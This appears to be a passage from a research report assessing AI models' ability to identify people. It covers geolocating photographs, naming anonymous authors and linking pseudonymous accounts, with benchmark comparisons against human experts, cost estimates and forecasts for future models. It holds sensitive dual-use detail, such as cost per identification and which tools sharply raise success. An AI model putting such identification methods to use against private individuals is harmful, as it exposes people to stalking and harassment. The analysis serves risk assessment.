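Whether the ability seems to jump, and when, depends on how the same guesses are scored. The median error falls in a straight line on a logarithmic scale. The share of guesses within 1 km barely changes at first, then rises by 34 percentage points with each of the last two models. The share within 25 km makes its largest gain earlier, when the median error falls from 100 km to 10 km.

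Bharadwaj and colleagues' country test shows a milder version of this with real guesses. Each model named five countries in order of likelihood. On the GeoGuessr images, InternVL2.5 gained 29 points between 1B and 8B when only the first guess counted, but 16 when any of the five could be correct. The stricter score also rose faster on the other two sets of images. The 4B model scored between the 1B and 8B models on the GeoGuessr images under both scoring methods, so neither method shows the ability appearing suddenly. Qwen3-VL did worse at 8B than at 4B, which fits neither a sudden nor a gradual rise.

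*Emergent Abilities in Large Language Models* (2025) raises the question of whether an ability should count as emergent if it jumps on an all-or-nothing measure but rises smoothly on a finer one. The finer measure is more useful for forecasting because it shows improvement earlier. The all-or-nothing measure may be better for judging danger, because a stalker could find someone's home from an estimate that is off by 40 metres but not from one that is off by 40 km. A jump produced by the scoring rule can therefore still correspond to a jump in harm.

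### Five steps in a row

An agent looking for the owner of an account has to pick out the revealing facts, search for them, find the right person among the results, prefer that person to the lookalikes and check the match. If all five steps must succeed, and each has the same chance independently of the others, overall success is that chance to the fifth power:

| Success at each step | Success at all five |
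| --- | --- |
| 50% | 3% |
| 70% | 17% |
| 90% | 59% |
| 95% | 77% |

Raising the success rate at each step from 50% to 70% adds only 14 points to the overall success rate, while raising it from 70% to 90% adds 42. A researcher who sees only the final result might think the agent had suddenly learned to identify people, when it had been improving at every step. Requiring high precision has the effect of adding another step, because the agent must also find the match convincing enough to report.

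In practice, the steps aren't independent. Someone with an unusual job and an unusual hobby is easier both to search for and to distinguish from similar people. In the extreme case, where the same 70% of people pass every step, overall success is 70% instead of 17%. Overall success then rises only as fast as success on the individual steps, without a sudden jump.

One weak step can also limit overall success. If a search service finds the right person only half the time, improving the other four steps from 50% to 95% raises overall success from 3% to 41%, and perfecting them would raise it only to 50%. Wen and Li's results suggest that search is such a bottleneck, since the models usually recognised the right person once that person appeared in the search results.

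Retrying has the opposite effect. Suppose an agent succeeds at each step of a five-step task 70% of the time, then learns to notice a failure and try once more. Its chance of success at each step rises to 91%, and its overall success rate rises from 17% to 62%, even though no single attempt has become more reliable. Learning to check its own work could therefore produce something close to a real jump in overall success.

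### One person and the average

The average identification rate can rise gradually even when each person becomes identifiable suddenly. If each of ten successive models could name another 60 of 1,000 pseudonymous writers, the rate would rise steadily from 0% to 60%, but each of the 600 identified writers would go from safe to exposed with a single release.

Desai and colleagues ran Fable 5.2 five times on the Reddit comments, and the results suggest that people do divide in this way. The model was right all five times on 25% of the comments and wrong all five times on 63%. If every comment had had the same 30% chance of a correct answer, those figures would have been about 0.2% and 17%.

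How consistently the model is right varies with how familiar it is with the writer. Fable 5.2 was right in all five runs on 93% of comments by the users it rated as most familiar, but on 0.4% of comments by those it rated as completely unfamiliar. The users in between are most at risk from a small improvement in the model, and extra reasoning effort raises its accuracy most for them.

This shows a sharp division at one moment, which doesn't necessarily mean a rapid change over time. A particular writer might still be identified only some of the time across several model releases. To find out, researchers would have to test the same comments on many successive models and publish anonymized results for each writer.

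The average itself could jump if many people became recognisable at the same time. This might happen to a forum's regular users if a company added the forum's whole archive to the training data for its next model. A test that covered only that forum could then show a large jump that was absent elsewhere. Desai and colleagues suggest that companies may favour programming forums in training to improve their models' coding, which could explain why Fable 5.2 names so many of those forums' users.

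### A series of 72 models

The longest series of results comes from a different part of Desai and colleagues' study, which measures how well models tell human writing from AI writing, not how well they identify people. Both skills may use a model's ability to recognize writing style, but identifying a person means choosing among millions of possible answers instead of two.

Desai and colleagues gave the same 860 documents to 72 models from 13 companies, released between July 2024 and November 2026. The models had no tools, and their reasoning settings varied. Each model had to decide whether a person or an AI had written the prose and whether a person or an AI had come up with the ideas, and a response counted as correct only if both answers were right. The score averages accuracy over the four possible combinations, so random guessing would get 25%.

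GPT-4o, from 2024, scored 27%, barely above guessing. GPT-5.2 reached 59% in 2025, and Fable 5.2 reached 91% in 2026. Across the 61 models with an ECI score, the correlation between accuracy and ECI was 0.94. This is good evidence that the skill grows with general ability, but weaker evidence that it grows smoothly. If ECI scores were evenly spread, a skill that jumped from absent to perfect in the middle of the range would still have a correlation of 0.87.

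The combined score also behaves as if a model had to succeed at two separate steps. GPT-5.2 was right about the prose 75% of the time and about the ideas 80% of the time. Multiplying these gives 60%, almost exactly its combined score. Fable 5.2 was right about the prose 94% of the time and about the ideas 97% of the time, which multiply to 91%.

OpenAI's models show how much the shape of the curve depends on the way the results are averaged. The first column below gives equal weight to the four combinations, and the second gives equal weight to every document:

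| Model, in order of release | Average of the four combinations | All documents |
| --- | --- | --- |
| o3 | 54.0% | 59.5% |
| GPT-5 | 51.4% | 55.6% |
| GPT-5.2 | 58.6% | 65.8% |
| GPT-5.4 | 61.4% | 69.2% |
| GPT-5.5 | 67.5% | 76.2% |
| GPT-5.6 Sol | 67.2% | 77.9% |
| GPT-6 Astra | 85.9% | 87.1% |
| GPT-6.1 Sol | 83.7% | 86.9% |

Between GPT-5.6 Sol and GPT-6 Astra, the score in the first column rises by 19 points and the score in the second by only nine. The main reason is that 50 of the 860 documents combine human prose with AI ideas, and these count for a quarter of the first score. Fable 5.2 scores ten points higher than Opus 5.5 (81%), and 8.5 of those points come from getting 17 more of these 50 documents right.

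In a separate series of tests, the steepest rise came at a different time. In *AI Has an Eye for AI*, the blogger n8programs turned reasoning off and asked models only whether a human or an AI wrote each of 100 passages. GPT-4 scored 52%. Between mid-2025 and early 2026, the GPT and Claude models rose above 90%, and Alibaba's Qwen3.6 Plus scored 83% two months after Qwen3.5 Plus scored 55%. In Desai and colleagues' harder test, the smaller 27B versions of those two Qwen releases scored almost the same, 48.5% and 49.3%.

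When n8programs showed GPT-4 four examples each of human and AI writing, its score at telling them apart rose from 52% to 85%. GPT-4 could already do most of the task and mainly lacked exposure to AI text, but a tester who had tried only the question without examples would have concluded that it lacked the skill. This suggests that some apparent jumps in ability come from changes in training data or in elicitation, the effort a tester makes to bring out the most a model can do. The company behind the Pangram detector supplied the credits for this work, but the comparison between GPT-4 with and without examples doesn't depend on its software.

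### New tools

A jump is most likely when a new kind of system arrives. In April 2025 OpenAI released o3 and o4-mini, its first reasoning models that could crop and zoom into a picture as part of their reasoning. The published geolocation scores don't show a dramatic leap, although zooming should have helped with distant shop signs. On the EarthWhere benchmark's YouTube images, without web search, o3 at high reasoning effort did somewhat better than GPT-4o and slightly worse than Gemini 2.5 Pro. In Grainge and colleagues' tests, o3's many missing answers could have hidden a real improvement. Measuring the effect of the image tools would require testing the same model with and without them, which neither comparison does.

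o3 scored 54% at telling human from AI writing, twice GPT-4o's score. Reasoning may explain part of the gain, but probably not all of it. The May 2025 version of DeepSeek's reasoning model R1 scored 38%, compared with 28% for DeepSeek V3, which was built on the same base model.

Adding web search produces a much clearer jump. In Wen and Li's test, it more than tripled the share of interviews for which Kimi K3 gave a high-confidence name, with the same model and reasoning effort. Changing the method can have an even larger effect. In Lermen and colleagues' LinkedIn test, the classical technique found almost nobody at 90% precision, while the full method found more than half. A graph of accuracy against model size wouldn't predict these jumps. A company can cause one at any time by connecting an existing model to a new source of data.

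### The missing measurements

Average scores across many people or photographs have mostly risen gradually with models' general ability, and the clearest jumps have come from tools and methods. The evidence for gradual growth is indirect because nobody has published a long series of results on identification itself. Desai and colleagues and Wen and Li tested identification, but their models are too recent to show how the ability began.

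A better test would give every size of model in a family the same texts and photographs, with the same tools and reasoning effort. It would need to cover thousands of people, so that a success rate of one in 1,000 didn't look like zero. It would also have to record how far each guess was from the true location, whether each step succeeded and the result for each person, since a single pass rate doesn't show these.

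Only the AI companies can do some of this work, because they keep most of the necessary information about their leading models secret. A researcher needs a model's training loss, and preferably copies of the model saved during training, to look for a threshold like the one Du and colleagues found. They would also need to know what was in the training data to tell whether a jump came from a more capable model or from a newly added forum archive.

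## Comparing models with skilled human analysts

A rising score doesn't show whether a model can do anything that people can't already do. That depends heavily on which people it is compared with. Given one holiday photograph, an ordinary person with a search engine might find the country. A hobbyist who has spent years learning the world's road signs might find the province, and a professional investigator with satellite maps and a week to work might find the balcony where the photographer stood. A model can also beat people on accuracy, speed or cost without beating them on the other two. In the best-known match so far, the model was more accurate but slower than its human opponent.

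### Ordinary people with a photograph

Luo, Lu and colleagues (2025), in *Doxing via the Lens*, took 500 photographs in California, including staged selfies, private homes and reflections in car bodies. They gave them to 13 models, counting two Claude models once with extended reasoning and once without, and to 268 people from Amazon Mechanical Turk, a website for small paid tasks. The people could search the web but had less than six months' experience of locating photographs. California's privacy law treats a location as precise if it is within about 564 metres, so Luo and colleagues counted how often each first guess came that close:

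| | Gave a usable address | Within 564 m, out of all photographs |
| --- | --- | --- |
| People | 99% | 6.0% |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 85% | 19.7% |
| GPT-5, medium reasoning effort | 78% | 17.4% |
| o3, medium reasoning effort | 81% | 14.7% |
| Llama 4 Maverick | 89% | 7.5% |
| Claude Opus 4, with extended reasoning | 16% | 4.9% |

Eight of the 13 model entries scored higher than the human analysts, though GPT-4o did so by only 0.02 points. The other five, Llama 4 Scout and the four Claude entries, each gave a usable address for about a third of the photographs or fewer, so their scores may reflect refusals more than skill.

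Luo and colleagues' participants had a median error of only 37 km, which is surprisingly good for novices. In *GeoAgent* (Mukherjee, Trivedi and colleagues, 2026), six volunteers with beginner or intermediate GeoGuessr experience played 380 rounds in Street View scenes from 100 cities around the world, and their median error was 996 km. Luo and colleagues' participants probably knew, or quickly worked out, that they were looking at California. Some may also have asked an AI model for help, which would make them harder to outperform than unaided people.

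Mukherjee and colleagues' volunteers used the same Street View interface as the models, which makes the comparison fairer. Gemini 3 Flash, limited to eight actions such as turning or moving forward, had a median error of 5 km and named the right city in 50% of rounds, compared with 7% for the volunteers. Claude Haiku 4.5 had the largest median error of the models, at 688 km. The six volunteers' mean errors ranged from 1,720 to 3,751 km, so another six people might have had quite a different average, but they would be very unlikely to have had a median error of 5 km. By 2025, general-purpose models were better than ordinary people at locating outdoor photographs.

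### Expert players

In 2023 PIGEON, a specialised model, became the first AI system to beat a famous GeoGuessr player. It won all six of its games against Trevor Rainbolt, a professional known for his videos. Six games against one player is a small sample, and PIGEON had trained on images from GeoGuessr.

The first well-known match with a general-purpose model came in April 2025, when Sam Patterson, a player rated just below the top division, played five rounds against OpenAI's o3. The model won by 23,179 points to 22,054. GeoGuessr doesn't publish its scoring rule, but players have worked out that on the world map it is close to

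points = 5,000 × e^(−d/1,492)

where d is the error in kilometres. By this formula, o3's average score corresponds to an error of about 113 km and Patterson's to about 187 km. The round-by-round scores put o3 closer in three of the five rounds, although Willison (2025) counts only two. Patterson was quicker. Hasnain (2025), in *o3 Beats a Master-Level Geoguessr Player*, quotes him as saying that most of his guesses took under two minutes, while o3 often took more than four.

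One dispute was about web search, which GeoGuessr players don't normally use. Patterson, quoted in Slashdot's *OpenAI's o3 Model Beats Master-Level Geoguessr Player*, accepts that search probably helped o3 in Austria, where it found a website that named the town, but says the model was still very capable in rounds without search. He also put false coordinates into the image files, which didn't mislead o3. He bases his broader claim, that o3 played at the level of a Master I player or better, on about 20 rounds.

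Another objection was that the pictures were too easy. In Astral Codex Ten's *Testing AI's GeoGuessr Genius*, Scott Alexander, who has no training in the game, reports that he could often get within 10 to 50 miles on the same images, and that about half of them had visible place names. When everyone finds the right town, the result depends on who happens to click nearest the right street. A few other people who tried Patterson's images also beat o3's score. The match is decent evidence that o3 was in the same class as a strong amateur, but five rounds can't show much more than that.

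Before he came across Patterson's match, Alexander had tried o3 on harder pictures, most of them old personal photographs that had never been online. He removed the metadata, flipped the images and used a long prompt written by the journalist Kelsey Piper. The model located a featureless plain on the border of Texas and New Mexico to within about 110 miles, and correctly placed a patch of bare rocks near Gorak Shep in Nepal. It put a Californian dormitory room in Ohio, a Michigan lawn in the Pacific Northwest and the Mekong in India. The most relevant failure for anyone worried about a stalker was that it placed Alexander's former house in Michigan in a suburb of Minneapolis.

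Readers who repeated the exercise got mixed results, which Alexander collected in Astral Codex Ten's *Highlights From The Comments On AI Geoguessr*. On one reader's ten photographs, o3 gave three correct answers, missed one location by 3 km and missed the other six by between 230 and 10,500 km, for a median error of about 255 km. The reader noticed that o3 did best at tourist destinations, where other people have taken many pictures. No human tried to locate Alexander's photographs or the reader's under matched conditions, so these tests don't show whether o3 could beat a skilled human analyst.

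### Champions

In *GeoRC*, Talreja, Diao and colleagues (2026) asked three players from GeoGuessr's top division to locate Street View images and explain their reasoning. Radu Casapu, the reigning world champion, named the right country for 97.3% of the images, and the other two for 96.7% and 90.0%. Gemini 2.5 Pro scored 91.2%, Gemini 3 Pro 90.4% and GPT-5 88.4%. The players' percentages appear to be based on the 150 images that all three saw, and the models' on the full set of 500, which may have been easier or harder. Casapu's six-point lead over the best model is still larger than chance would usually produce, but that model was about level with the third player.

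*GeoGuesser Bench* (Mao, Wang and colleagues, November 2026) tested 23 models on 42 rounds from the finals of the 2023 and 2024 world championships. The better of the two finalists' guesses averaged 4,770 points, equivalent to an error of 70 km. The best model, Claude Opus 4.8, averaged 4,352 points, equivalent to 207 km.

The humans and the models each had advantages. The finalists had one minute per round and could click on a map. The models could take up to 40 steps to look around, but had to state coordinates without a map or web search. The human score also used the better of the two players' guesses, which made it higher than either player would get alone. Mao and colleagues found no sign that models had memorised these televised rounds, since most models scored higher on 80 other locations never used in a competition.

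Opus 4.8 did better when it could look around but not move, scoring 4,646 points, which corresponds to an error of about 110 km. This is 124 points behind the finalists, roughly the standard error of its main score, so the gap could be due to chance. However, the comparison slightly favors Opus 4.8 because it uses the model's best result from several set-ups.

Many models lost more points by failing to answer than by guessing badly. Across all 23 models, 46% of the championship rounds scored zero, mostly because the model ran out of steps or declined to guess. Claude Fable 5 ran out of steps in 15 of its 42 rounds and averaged 2,821 points overall. If those 15 rounds all scored zero, it averaged about 4,390 on the other 27, about the same as Opus 4.8. A small change to the set-up could therefore move a model from far below the finalists to just behind them.

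Casapu told Georgia Tech (2026) in July that perhaps only a handful of players could still outperform some of the top models, and that soon there might be none. This fits the test results, in which general-purpose models reached the level of strong amateurs around April 2025 and were close behind the best players in the world by late 2026. Neither *GeoRC* nor *GeoGuesser Bench* tested Fable 5.2, which may already have closed the gap.

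Models are probably faster as well when they don't use tools. In *GeoGuessBench*, an undated test on up to 100 Street View locations, each model gave one answer from four still views. o3 took about 10 seconds per location and Gemini 3 Pro took 49, both within the minute that championship players get, but Grok 4 took 145. Every model cost about five cents or less per location. o3 was therefore probably slow against Patterson because it repeatedly cropped images and searched.

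### The claim of superhuman skill

Anthropic's *Measuring tactical intelligence targeting and conventional weapons capabilities of AI models* (September 2026) makes the boldest claim, describing leading models as approaching superhuman ability at locating outdoor photographs. Claude Mythos Preview, without tools, had a median error of 37 km on 6,000 Flickr photographs and placed 23.7% of them within 1 km. The median error was 181 km for Opus 5 and 385 km for the open model Kimi K3. For comparison with humans, Anthropic used the PIGEON paper's median errors of 151 km for GeoGuessr's top division and 1,714 km for its much weaker Gold Division.

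Those players were guessing Street View locations, not the locations of the Flickr photographs. Anthropic points out that they could look and move around, which should have helped them. But Street View can put a player on an empty road anywhere, whereas people photograph things that interest them. The gap between GPT-4.1's results on social-media-style and roadside pictures shows that the choice of pictures can matter more than the difference between Mythos Preview and a champion. Anthropic's test is therefore good evidence that Mythos Preview is much better than Opus 5 at locating photographs, but weak evidence that it is better than Casapu.

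### Professional investigators

Bellingcat, an investigative group known for working out where photographs and videos were taken, tested Anthropic's claim in October 2026. In *Can LLMs Supercharge Geolocations?*, Postma and Ramalho (2026) report big improvements but conclude that humans remain key.

An investigator has a harder job than a GeoGuessr player. To use a photograph as evidence of an airstrike, for instance, the investigator has to find the exact spot and prove the location to a sceptical reader, usually by matching buildings and roads with satellite images. An investigator using a model with a median error of 37 km would still have to do most of that work.

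Models are also worse than experts at explaining their answers. Talreja and colleagues scored how well each explanation agreed with an expert's, on a scale of 0 to 100. Experts averaged 57 against one another, and the best model, GPT-4.1, scored 44. As a control, the researchers told a language model the country and city and had it make up clues without seeing the picture. Those explanations scored 18. Llama 3.2 11B, which saw the pictures, scored only 24. James Hays, one of the researchers, told Georgia Tech that he thinks models recognise a place first and then look for supporting evidence, some of which they invent. An investigator would have to check every clue before publishing.

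Models should be compared with professionals who have their usual tools, since investigators use software too. In June 2025, Bellingcat ran 500 trials comparing models with Google Lens, a free and widely used tool for finding similar pictures. According to the Global Investigative Journalism Network's *Updated Test of 24 LLMs for Geolocation*, o4-mini-high was the clear winner, but Google Lens beat most of the other models. An investigator using Google Lens would be harder for those models to beat than the tool alone.

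There is still no good evidence that a model working alone can match a professional who has several days and a full set of tools. Talreja and colleagues suggest that the strongest system may be a person and a model working together.

### Personal attributes

Staab and colleagues' test of how well models infer personal attributes can't show that a model outperforms people, because it treated human labellers' answers as correct. Any disagreement with a labeller counted as GPT-4's mistake, even if GPT-4 was right about the Reddit user.

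Staab and colleagues estimated that people took about 240 times as long as the model in this test and cost about 100 times as much. Models were therefore faster and cheaper than careful readers by October 2023, but it is unclear whether they were also more accurate.

Khan and colleagues' data would help settle the question, because their Reddit users had stated their own age and sex, so a human reader's guesses could be checked in the same way as a model's. I would like to know how a careful person would do on the comments GPT-4o read. I expect people would do well on a short comment history but tire badly on a long one.

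### Faces

Of these abilities, face recognition offers the best comparison with humans. Phillips and colleagues (2018) gave 20 difficult pairs of photographs to forensic face examiners, "super-recognisers" (people with an unusual natural talent for recognising faces), students and four algorithms. Each rated how likely it was that the two photographs showed the same person. The examiners had up to three months and could use their normal tools.

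The researchers measured accuracy by AUC, the chance that a matching pair gets a higher rating than a non-matching one. The median was 0.93 for examiners, 0.83 for super-recognisers and 0.68 for students. An algorithm from 2015 scored 0.68 and the best one from 2017 scored 0.96, so in two years algorithms went from the level of the median student to above that of the median examiner. Averaging one examiner's ratings with the best algorithm's raised the median to 1.0, which was better than combining the ratings of two examiners.

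The test used only twenty pairs, but the NIST results show that specialised algorithms have improved a great deal since then. Algorithms have always been far better than people at searching a gallery. A person who spent one second on each face would need over 3,300 hours to look through 12 million faces.

None of this applies to general-purpose models. The open ones that Otroshi Shahreza and Marcel tested in 2025 did far worse than a small specialised system at comparing two faces, and there seems to be no published study comparing current general-purpose models with forensic examiners. A police force that wants the most accurate answer should still use a specialised algorithm and have an examiner check its results.

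### Authors and accounts

Among the studies of language models, only Gloire and Mitra measured how well people can name the author of a text. The graduate researchers they tested scored below chance, so that score can't serve as a human baseline.

Account linking lacks even that comparison. Lermen and colleagues write that their agent does in minutes what could take a dedicated investigator hours, but they didn't time an investigator. Anthropic's test comes slightly closer. Models had to work out which simulated accounts on four platforms belonged to the same invented person, in two fictional protest movements. A typical case contained about 37,000 words, which Anthropic estimates would take an analyst two and a half hours just to read. Mythos Preview finished its whole assessment in about 11 minutes.

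That makes the model roughly 14 times as fast as reading alone. The comparison doesn't show who would be more accurate, because no analyst did the task, and Anthropic warns that the generated posts were repetitive and not fully realistic. A good investigator may notice a pattern that a model misses, or may phone someone for information.

### The cost of one correct identification

Lermen and colleagues' web agent correctly identified 226 of 338 Hacker News users and cost $1 to $4 per profile. An investigator who charged $50 an hour, spent two hours on each profile and succeeded equally often would cost $100 per profile. The hourly rate and the time per profile are assumptions, since nobody has measured them for this task.

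| | Agent | Investigator |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Cost per profile | $1 to $4 | $100 |
| Cost of all 338 | $338 to $1,352 | $33,800 |
| Cost per correct identification | $1.50 to $5.98 | $150 |

On these assumptions the agent is between 25 and 100 times cheaper. Even if the investigator identified all 338 people, each identification would cost $100, about 17 times the agent's higher figure. The two can also be compared without guessing how long the work takes. At $50 an hour, $1 buys 72 seconds of an investigator's time and $4 buys just under five minutes, so the agent is cheaper unless a person can finish a profile in that time.

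These figures exclude the cost of checking. Of the 251 names the agent proposed, 25 were wrong, so a careful user would want to check them all. If a person takes 15 minutes to check each name at the same hourly rate, checking adds about $14 per correct identification, which is more than the agent costs. The investigator has presumably checked already, and is then only seven to ten times as expensive as the agent with checking included. A harasser may not bother to check, which makes the attack cheaper and puts the people wrongly named at risk.

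Success is also much rarer with people who haven't advertised their identities. Wen and Li verified matches for 43 of the 1,250 Anthropic interviews. If each attempt cost $1 to $4, that would be about $29 to $116 per person found. The investigator from the example would need 2,500 hours, more than a year of full-time work, to try all the interviews. They would charge about $2,900 per person found, which few people would pay to identify strangers who talked about their jobs.

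### Cheaper or more capable?

Lermen and colleagues think models threaten pseudonymous users mainly by lowering the cost of identifying them, since a skilled investigator could follow the same clues. Another of Anthropic's tests supports this. Six models with a restricted search tool tried to work out where 1,697 Twitter users lived from one week of their posts. At least one model reliably placed 135 of the users within 1 km of home. Of these, 70% had mentioned a specific place, such as a student hall, a named venue or a street. Another 13% had revealed their location through dialect, slang, local radio or sports teams, and Anthropic attributes the remaining 17% mostly to luck. A patient person with a search engine could have followed nearly all of those clues.

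Naming authors from memory is harder to explain as human work done at lower cost. Fable 5.2 correctly named the reviewer for more than half of the unpublished ICML reviews for which it gave a name, without a list of candidates or any writing samples. An experienced researcher might recognise a few colleagues by the complaints they often make, but nobody knows the habits of 3,342 reviewers, let alone those of the regulars on 32 Reddit forums as well.

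Most reviewers have a colleague who would recognise their style, so a defender of the cost argument could reply that some person could make each of these identifications. But to know which colleague to ask, an investigator would already have to suspect the right reviewer. With enough money, a team could instead collect writing samples from everyone in the field and compare them with the review one by one. That could plausibly work for a conference with a known list of reviewers, but not for an unsigned text that anyone could have written.

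I think the cost argument is right about web agents, which mostly run searches that a person could run. But it understates the change in identifying authors, where a model's breadth of memory lets it start without any suspects. By autumn 2026, that breadth clearly exceeded any single person's. A close colleague may well still be better than a model at recognising one particular writer.

### A fair test

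Researchers could compare how well models and human investigators link accounts by recruiting volunteers who have pseudonymous accounts and agree to let strangers try to identify them. The volunteers should include people with almost no public presence, because if they all had LinkedIn pages, the test would mostly measure speed at searching LinkedIn. Ordinary people, experienced hobbyists, professionals and the models would then work on the same accounts, all with the option to decline to answer.

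Giving everyone identical tools would show who reasons better, but professionals would lose the databases and satellite images they rely on. The researchers should therefore run the test a second time with the tools each side normally uses. They should also record everyone's best answer after ten minutes, two hours and a full day, because a model might be ahead at ten minutes but behind after a full day, and a single time limit would hide this. They should pay people for correct answers and penalize wrong names, to encourage them to keep trying without submitting weak guesses.

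Some groups of analysts should work with a model. Phillips and colleagues approximated this by combining forensic examiners' ratings with an algorithm's. If an investigator with a model does much better than either alone, comparing them only separately would understate the danger from a skilled attacker.

The other abilities need slightly different tests. Tests of locating photographs should use new images from many countries, including some taken inside homes. For personal attributes, the correct answers should come from the people who wrote the posts. When testing authorship, researchers should record how many of the writers each human judge already knows, to separate skill at recognising a style from the number of styles the judge has learned.

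The main obstacle to comparing models with skilled analysts is probably money. A simple comparison needs about 350 accounts on each side to distinguish reliably between success rates of 60% and 70%. At two hours per account and $50 an hour, having one investigator try each account would cost $35,000, and investigators differ enough that several should try each one. Running the agent on the same accounts would cost at most $1,400.

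## Forecasting the next models

AI models in late 2027 will be able to read what people post today, so anyone deciding what to post under a pseudonym is already guessing how well those models will identify people. Companies also have to guess, because they plan safeguards before a model is finished.

### Building a forecast

A forecast needs a test on which scores are far from both zero and the maximum. In the authorship tests by Desai and colleagues, DeepSeek V4.1 Flash named the writers of only 2.4% of the stories, which is too close to zero to show a trend. Fable 5.2 named every novelist with more than 10,000 Goodreads ratings, so no later model can beat it on that group. Its score of 31% on Reddit comments is a much better starting point. Tests also become less useful as models improve. SemiAnalysis, a research firm, compares models era by era, and for mid-2023 it uses tests such as GSM8K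 (maths word problems) and TriviaQA, which suited the best models of the time.

The forecaster then chooses a predictor. Training compute works well within one family of models, but companies keep the figures for their leading models secret. Release dates are public, but they don't distinguish a small, cheap model from a large, expensive one released the same week. The ECI avoids both problems, but the forecaster has to predict it too, since nobody knows the ECI of an unreleased model.

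Estimates of how fast the ECI rises vary. Epoch AI estimated that the best score had risen by about 14 points a year since September 2024. Mozilla's *The State of Open Source AI* (2026) reports that the gap between open and closed models has averaged 8 points, or about four months, which crudely suggests a rise of 24 points a year. After a year the two estimates differ by ten points, which can greatly change the expected score on a single benchmark.

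Next comes the curve. A straight line adds the same number of percentage points at every step and eventually passes 100%. A logistic curve is S-shaped. It rises slowly near zero, fastest in the middle and slowly again near its ceiling:

accuracy = ceiling / (1 + e^(−slope × (predictor − midpoint)))

A forecaster can test the choice by fitting the curve to the older models and checking how well it predicts the newest ones. No series of identification scores is long enough for this test, but Desai and colleagues' series of scores for telling human from AI writing is. It includes five OpenAI models, from GPT-5 in August 2025 to GPT-5.6 Sol in July 2026, all at medium reasoning effort. A straight line fitted to their scores by release date is within three points of each score. Extended to 3 September 2026, the line predicts 72%, and a logistic curve predicts 71%. GPT-6 Astra, which OpenAI released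 that day, scored 86%.

That score gives equal weight to each combination of human and AI prose and ideas. If every document counts equally, the same method forecasts 83%, and the true result was 87%. Changing the measure this way cut the error from 14 points to four, while the choice of curve hardly mattered here. The first forecast missed even though the curve closely fit the older models' results, so a forecaster should base the range on errors like this one rather than on the closeness of the fit.

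### One law for many models

Researchers traditionally studied scaling by training a series of models of different sizes, which is expensive. Ruan (2024), in *Observational Scaling Laws and the Predictability of Language Model Performance*, used about 100 models that were already public. Different families turn compute into ability with different efficiency, so a single curve of score against compute doesn't fit them all. Ruan's solution is to put a small set of general abilities between the two. With just one such ability, the idea is

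ability = a + b × log(compute)

score = 1 / (1 + e^(−(c × ability + d)))

where a and b belong to the model family, and c and d belong to the task. The forecaster estimates ability from standard benchmarks, then uses the existing models to learn how ability translates into a score on the task of interest.

Ruan found that several supposedly emergent abilities followed smooth S-shaped curves that could be predicted from small models' results. The method also predicted GPT-4's performance as an agent from simpler, non-agent tests. This suggests that similar forecasts may work for account linking, where an agent has to combine several skills.

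It may work less well for naming authors, which also depends on whose writing a model has learned. Google released Gemini 4 Carbon four weeks after Gemini 4 Argon, and Desai and colleagues tested both at medium effort:

| Test, no tools | Argon | Carbon |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Telling human from AI writing | 73.5% | 82.4% |
| Naming authors: private reviews | 40.7% | 40.3% |
| Naming authors: papers | 31.7% | 31.9% |
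| Naming authors: stories | 18.7% | 19.7% |
| Naming authors: Reddit comments | 10.0% | 12.0% |

Carbon is much better than Argon at recognising AI text but barely better at naming people. GPT-6.1 Sol also beats Argon at recognising AI text, scoring 83.7%, but names only half as many Reddit users as Argon does. A forecast based only on general ability would get these comparisons wrong.

A forecaster could use the familiarity rating to predict separately how many writers the next model will know and how often it will name the ones it knows. Opus 5.5 gave an average rating of at least 1.5 out of 3 to the writers of 32% of the Reddit comments it answered. It named the right user for 44% of those comments and 4% of the rest, or 17% overall. Argon knew far fewer writers, giving such a rating for only 7% of the comments, but it named the right user for 66% of those.

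### From 17% to 31%, and then?

Without tools, Opus 5.5 scored 16.8% on the 1,258 Reddit comments and Fable 5.2 scored 31.1%. Anthropic released them 48 days apart, in September and November 2026. Suppose another model is as far ahead of Fable 5.2 as Fable 5.2 is of Opus 5.5.

If scores rise in a straight line, the next model gains another 14.3 points and scores 45.4%. If they follow a logistic curve with a ceiling of 100%, each equal step multiplies the odds of a correct answer by the same factor. The odds rose from 0.202 (16.8 to 83.2) for Opus 5.5 to 0.451 (31.1 to 68.9) for Fable 5.2, a factor of 2.24. Multiplying by 2.24 again gives odds of 1.01, or a score of 50.2%.

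The two scores can't show which curve is right, because each curve has two adjustable numbers and can pass exactly through any two points. Each score is also uncertain by two or three percentage points because the sample of comments is limited, and extending a line beyond the scores magnifies that uncertainty. Testing a third model, even an old one, would help because the curves also differ for earlier models. For a model one equal step before Opus 5.5, the straight line gives 2.5% and the logistic curve gives 8.3%.

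### Matching the effort

Opus 5.5 ran at medium reasoning effort and Fable 5.2 at high, so the comparison mixes a better model with more thinking. Desai and colleagues' smaller test, on 442 comments, makes it possible to separate the two. These are the scores on accounts that each model rated at least a little familiar:

| Reasoning effort | Opus 5.5 | Fable 5.2 |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Low | 51.9% | 67.5% |
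| Medium | 55.5% | 68.9% |
| High | 56.0% | 69.8% |
| Maximum | 68.7% | 80.2% |

Fable 5.2 leads Opus 5.5 by 13.4 points when both run at medium effort. The lead is 14.3 points when Fable 5.2 runs at high effort and Opus 5.5 stays at medium, so the mismatch in effort adds only about one point. Raising Opus 5.5 to maximum effort makes a much larger difference. It then matches Fable 5.2 at medium, so a user willing to pay for more thinking can get roughly the next model's accuracy early.

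However, the two columns don't describe the same people, because each model sorted the accounts by its own familiarity rating. If Fable 5.2 recognises more accounts, its group may include obscure users whom Opus 5.5 left out. The lead on a fixed set of accounts could be larger or smaller than 13 points.

With the matched scores, the two curves also switch order. After another step of the same size, the straight line reaches 82% and the logistic curve, which is already flattening, reaches 80%.

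Opus 5.5 and Fable 5.2 differ in product line as well as effort. In the test on AI writing, Fable 5.2 cost $195 per 1,000 documents and Opus 5.5 cost $55. Anthropic released Fable 5.1 three weeks before Opus 5.5, but Desai and colleagues didn't test it at naming people. If it would have scored 25%, for example, the Fable line improved by only six points that autumn, and most of the apparent 14-point gain came from switching to a more expensive line.

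### People who have written little

Neither curve accounts for people who have published too little for a model to learn to recognise them. This matters because the forecasts for busy and quiet accounts differ widely. Among forum users with more than 500 posts and comments a year, accuracy rose from 36% to 69%, and extending that rise in a straight line gives an impossible 102% for the next step. Among those with 1 to 50, accuracy rose from 7% to 13%, and the same method gives 18%.

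About half of the comments (616 of 1,258) came from accounts with 50 or fewer. Suppose models can never name the writers of more than a quarter of those comments, but eventually name the writers of 95% of the rest. The overall ceiling is then about 60%. These shares are assumptions, but a ceiling of this kind has a large effect after a step or two:

| Curve | Next equal step | The step after |
| --- | --- | --- |
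| Straight line | 45% | 60% |
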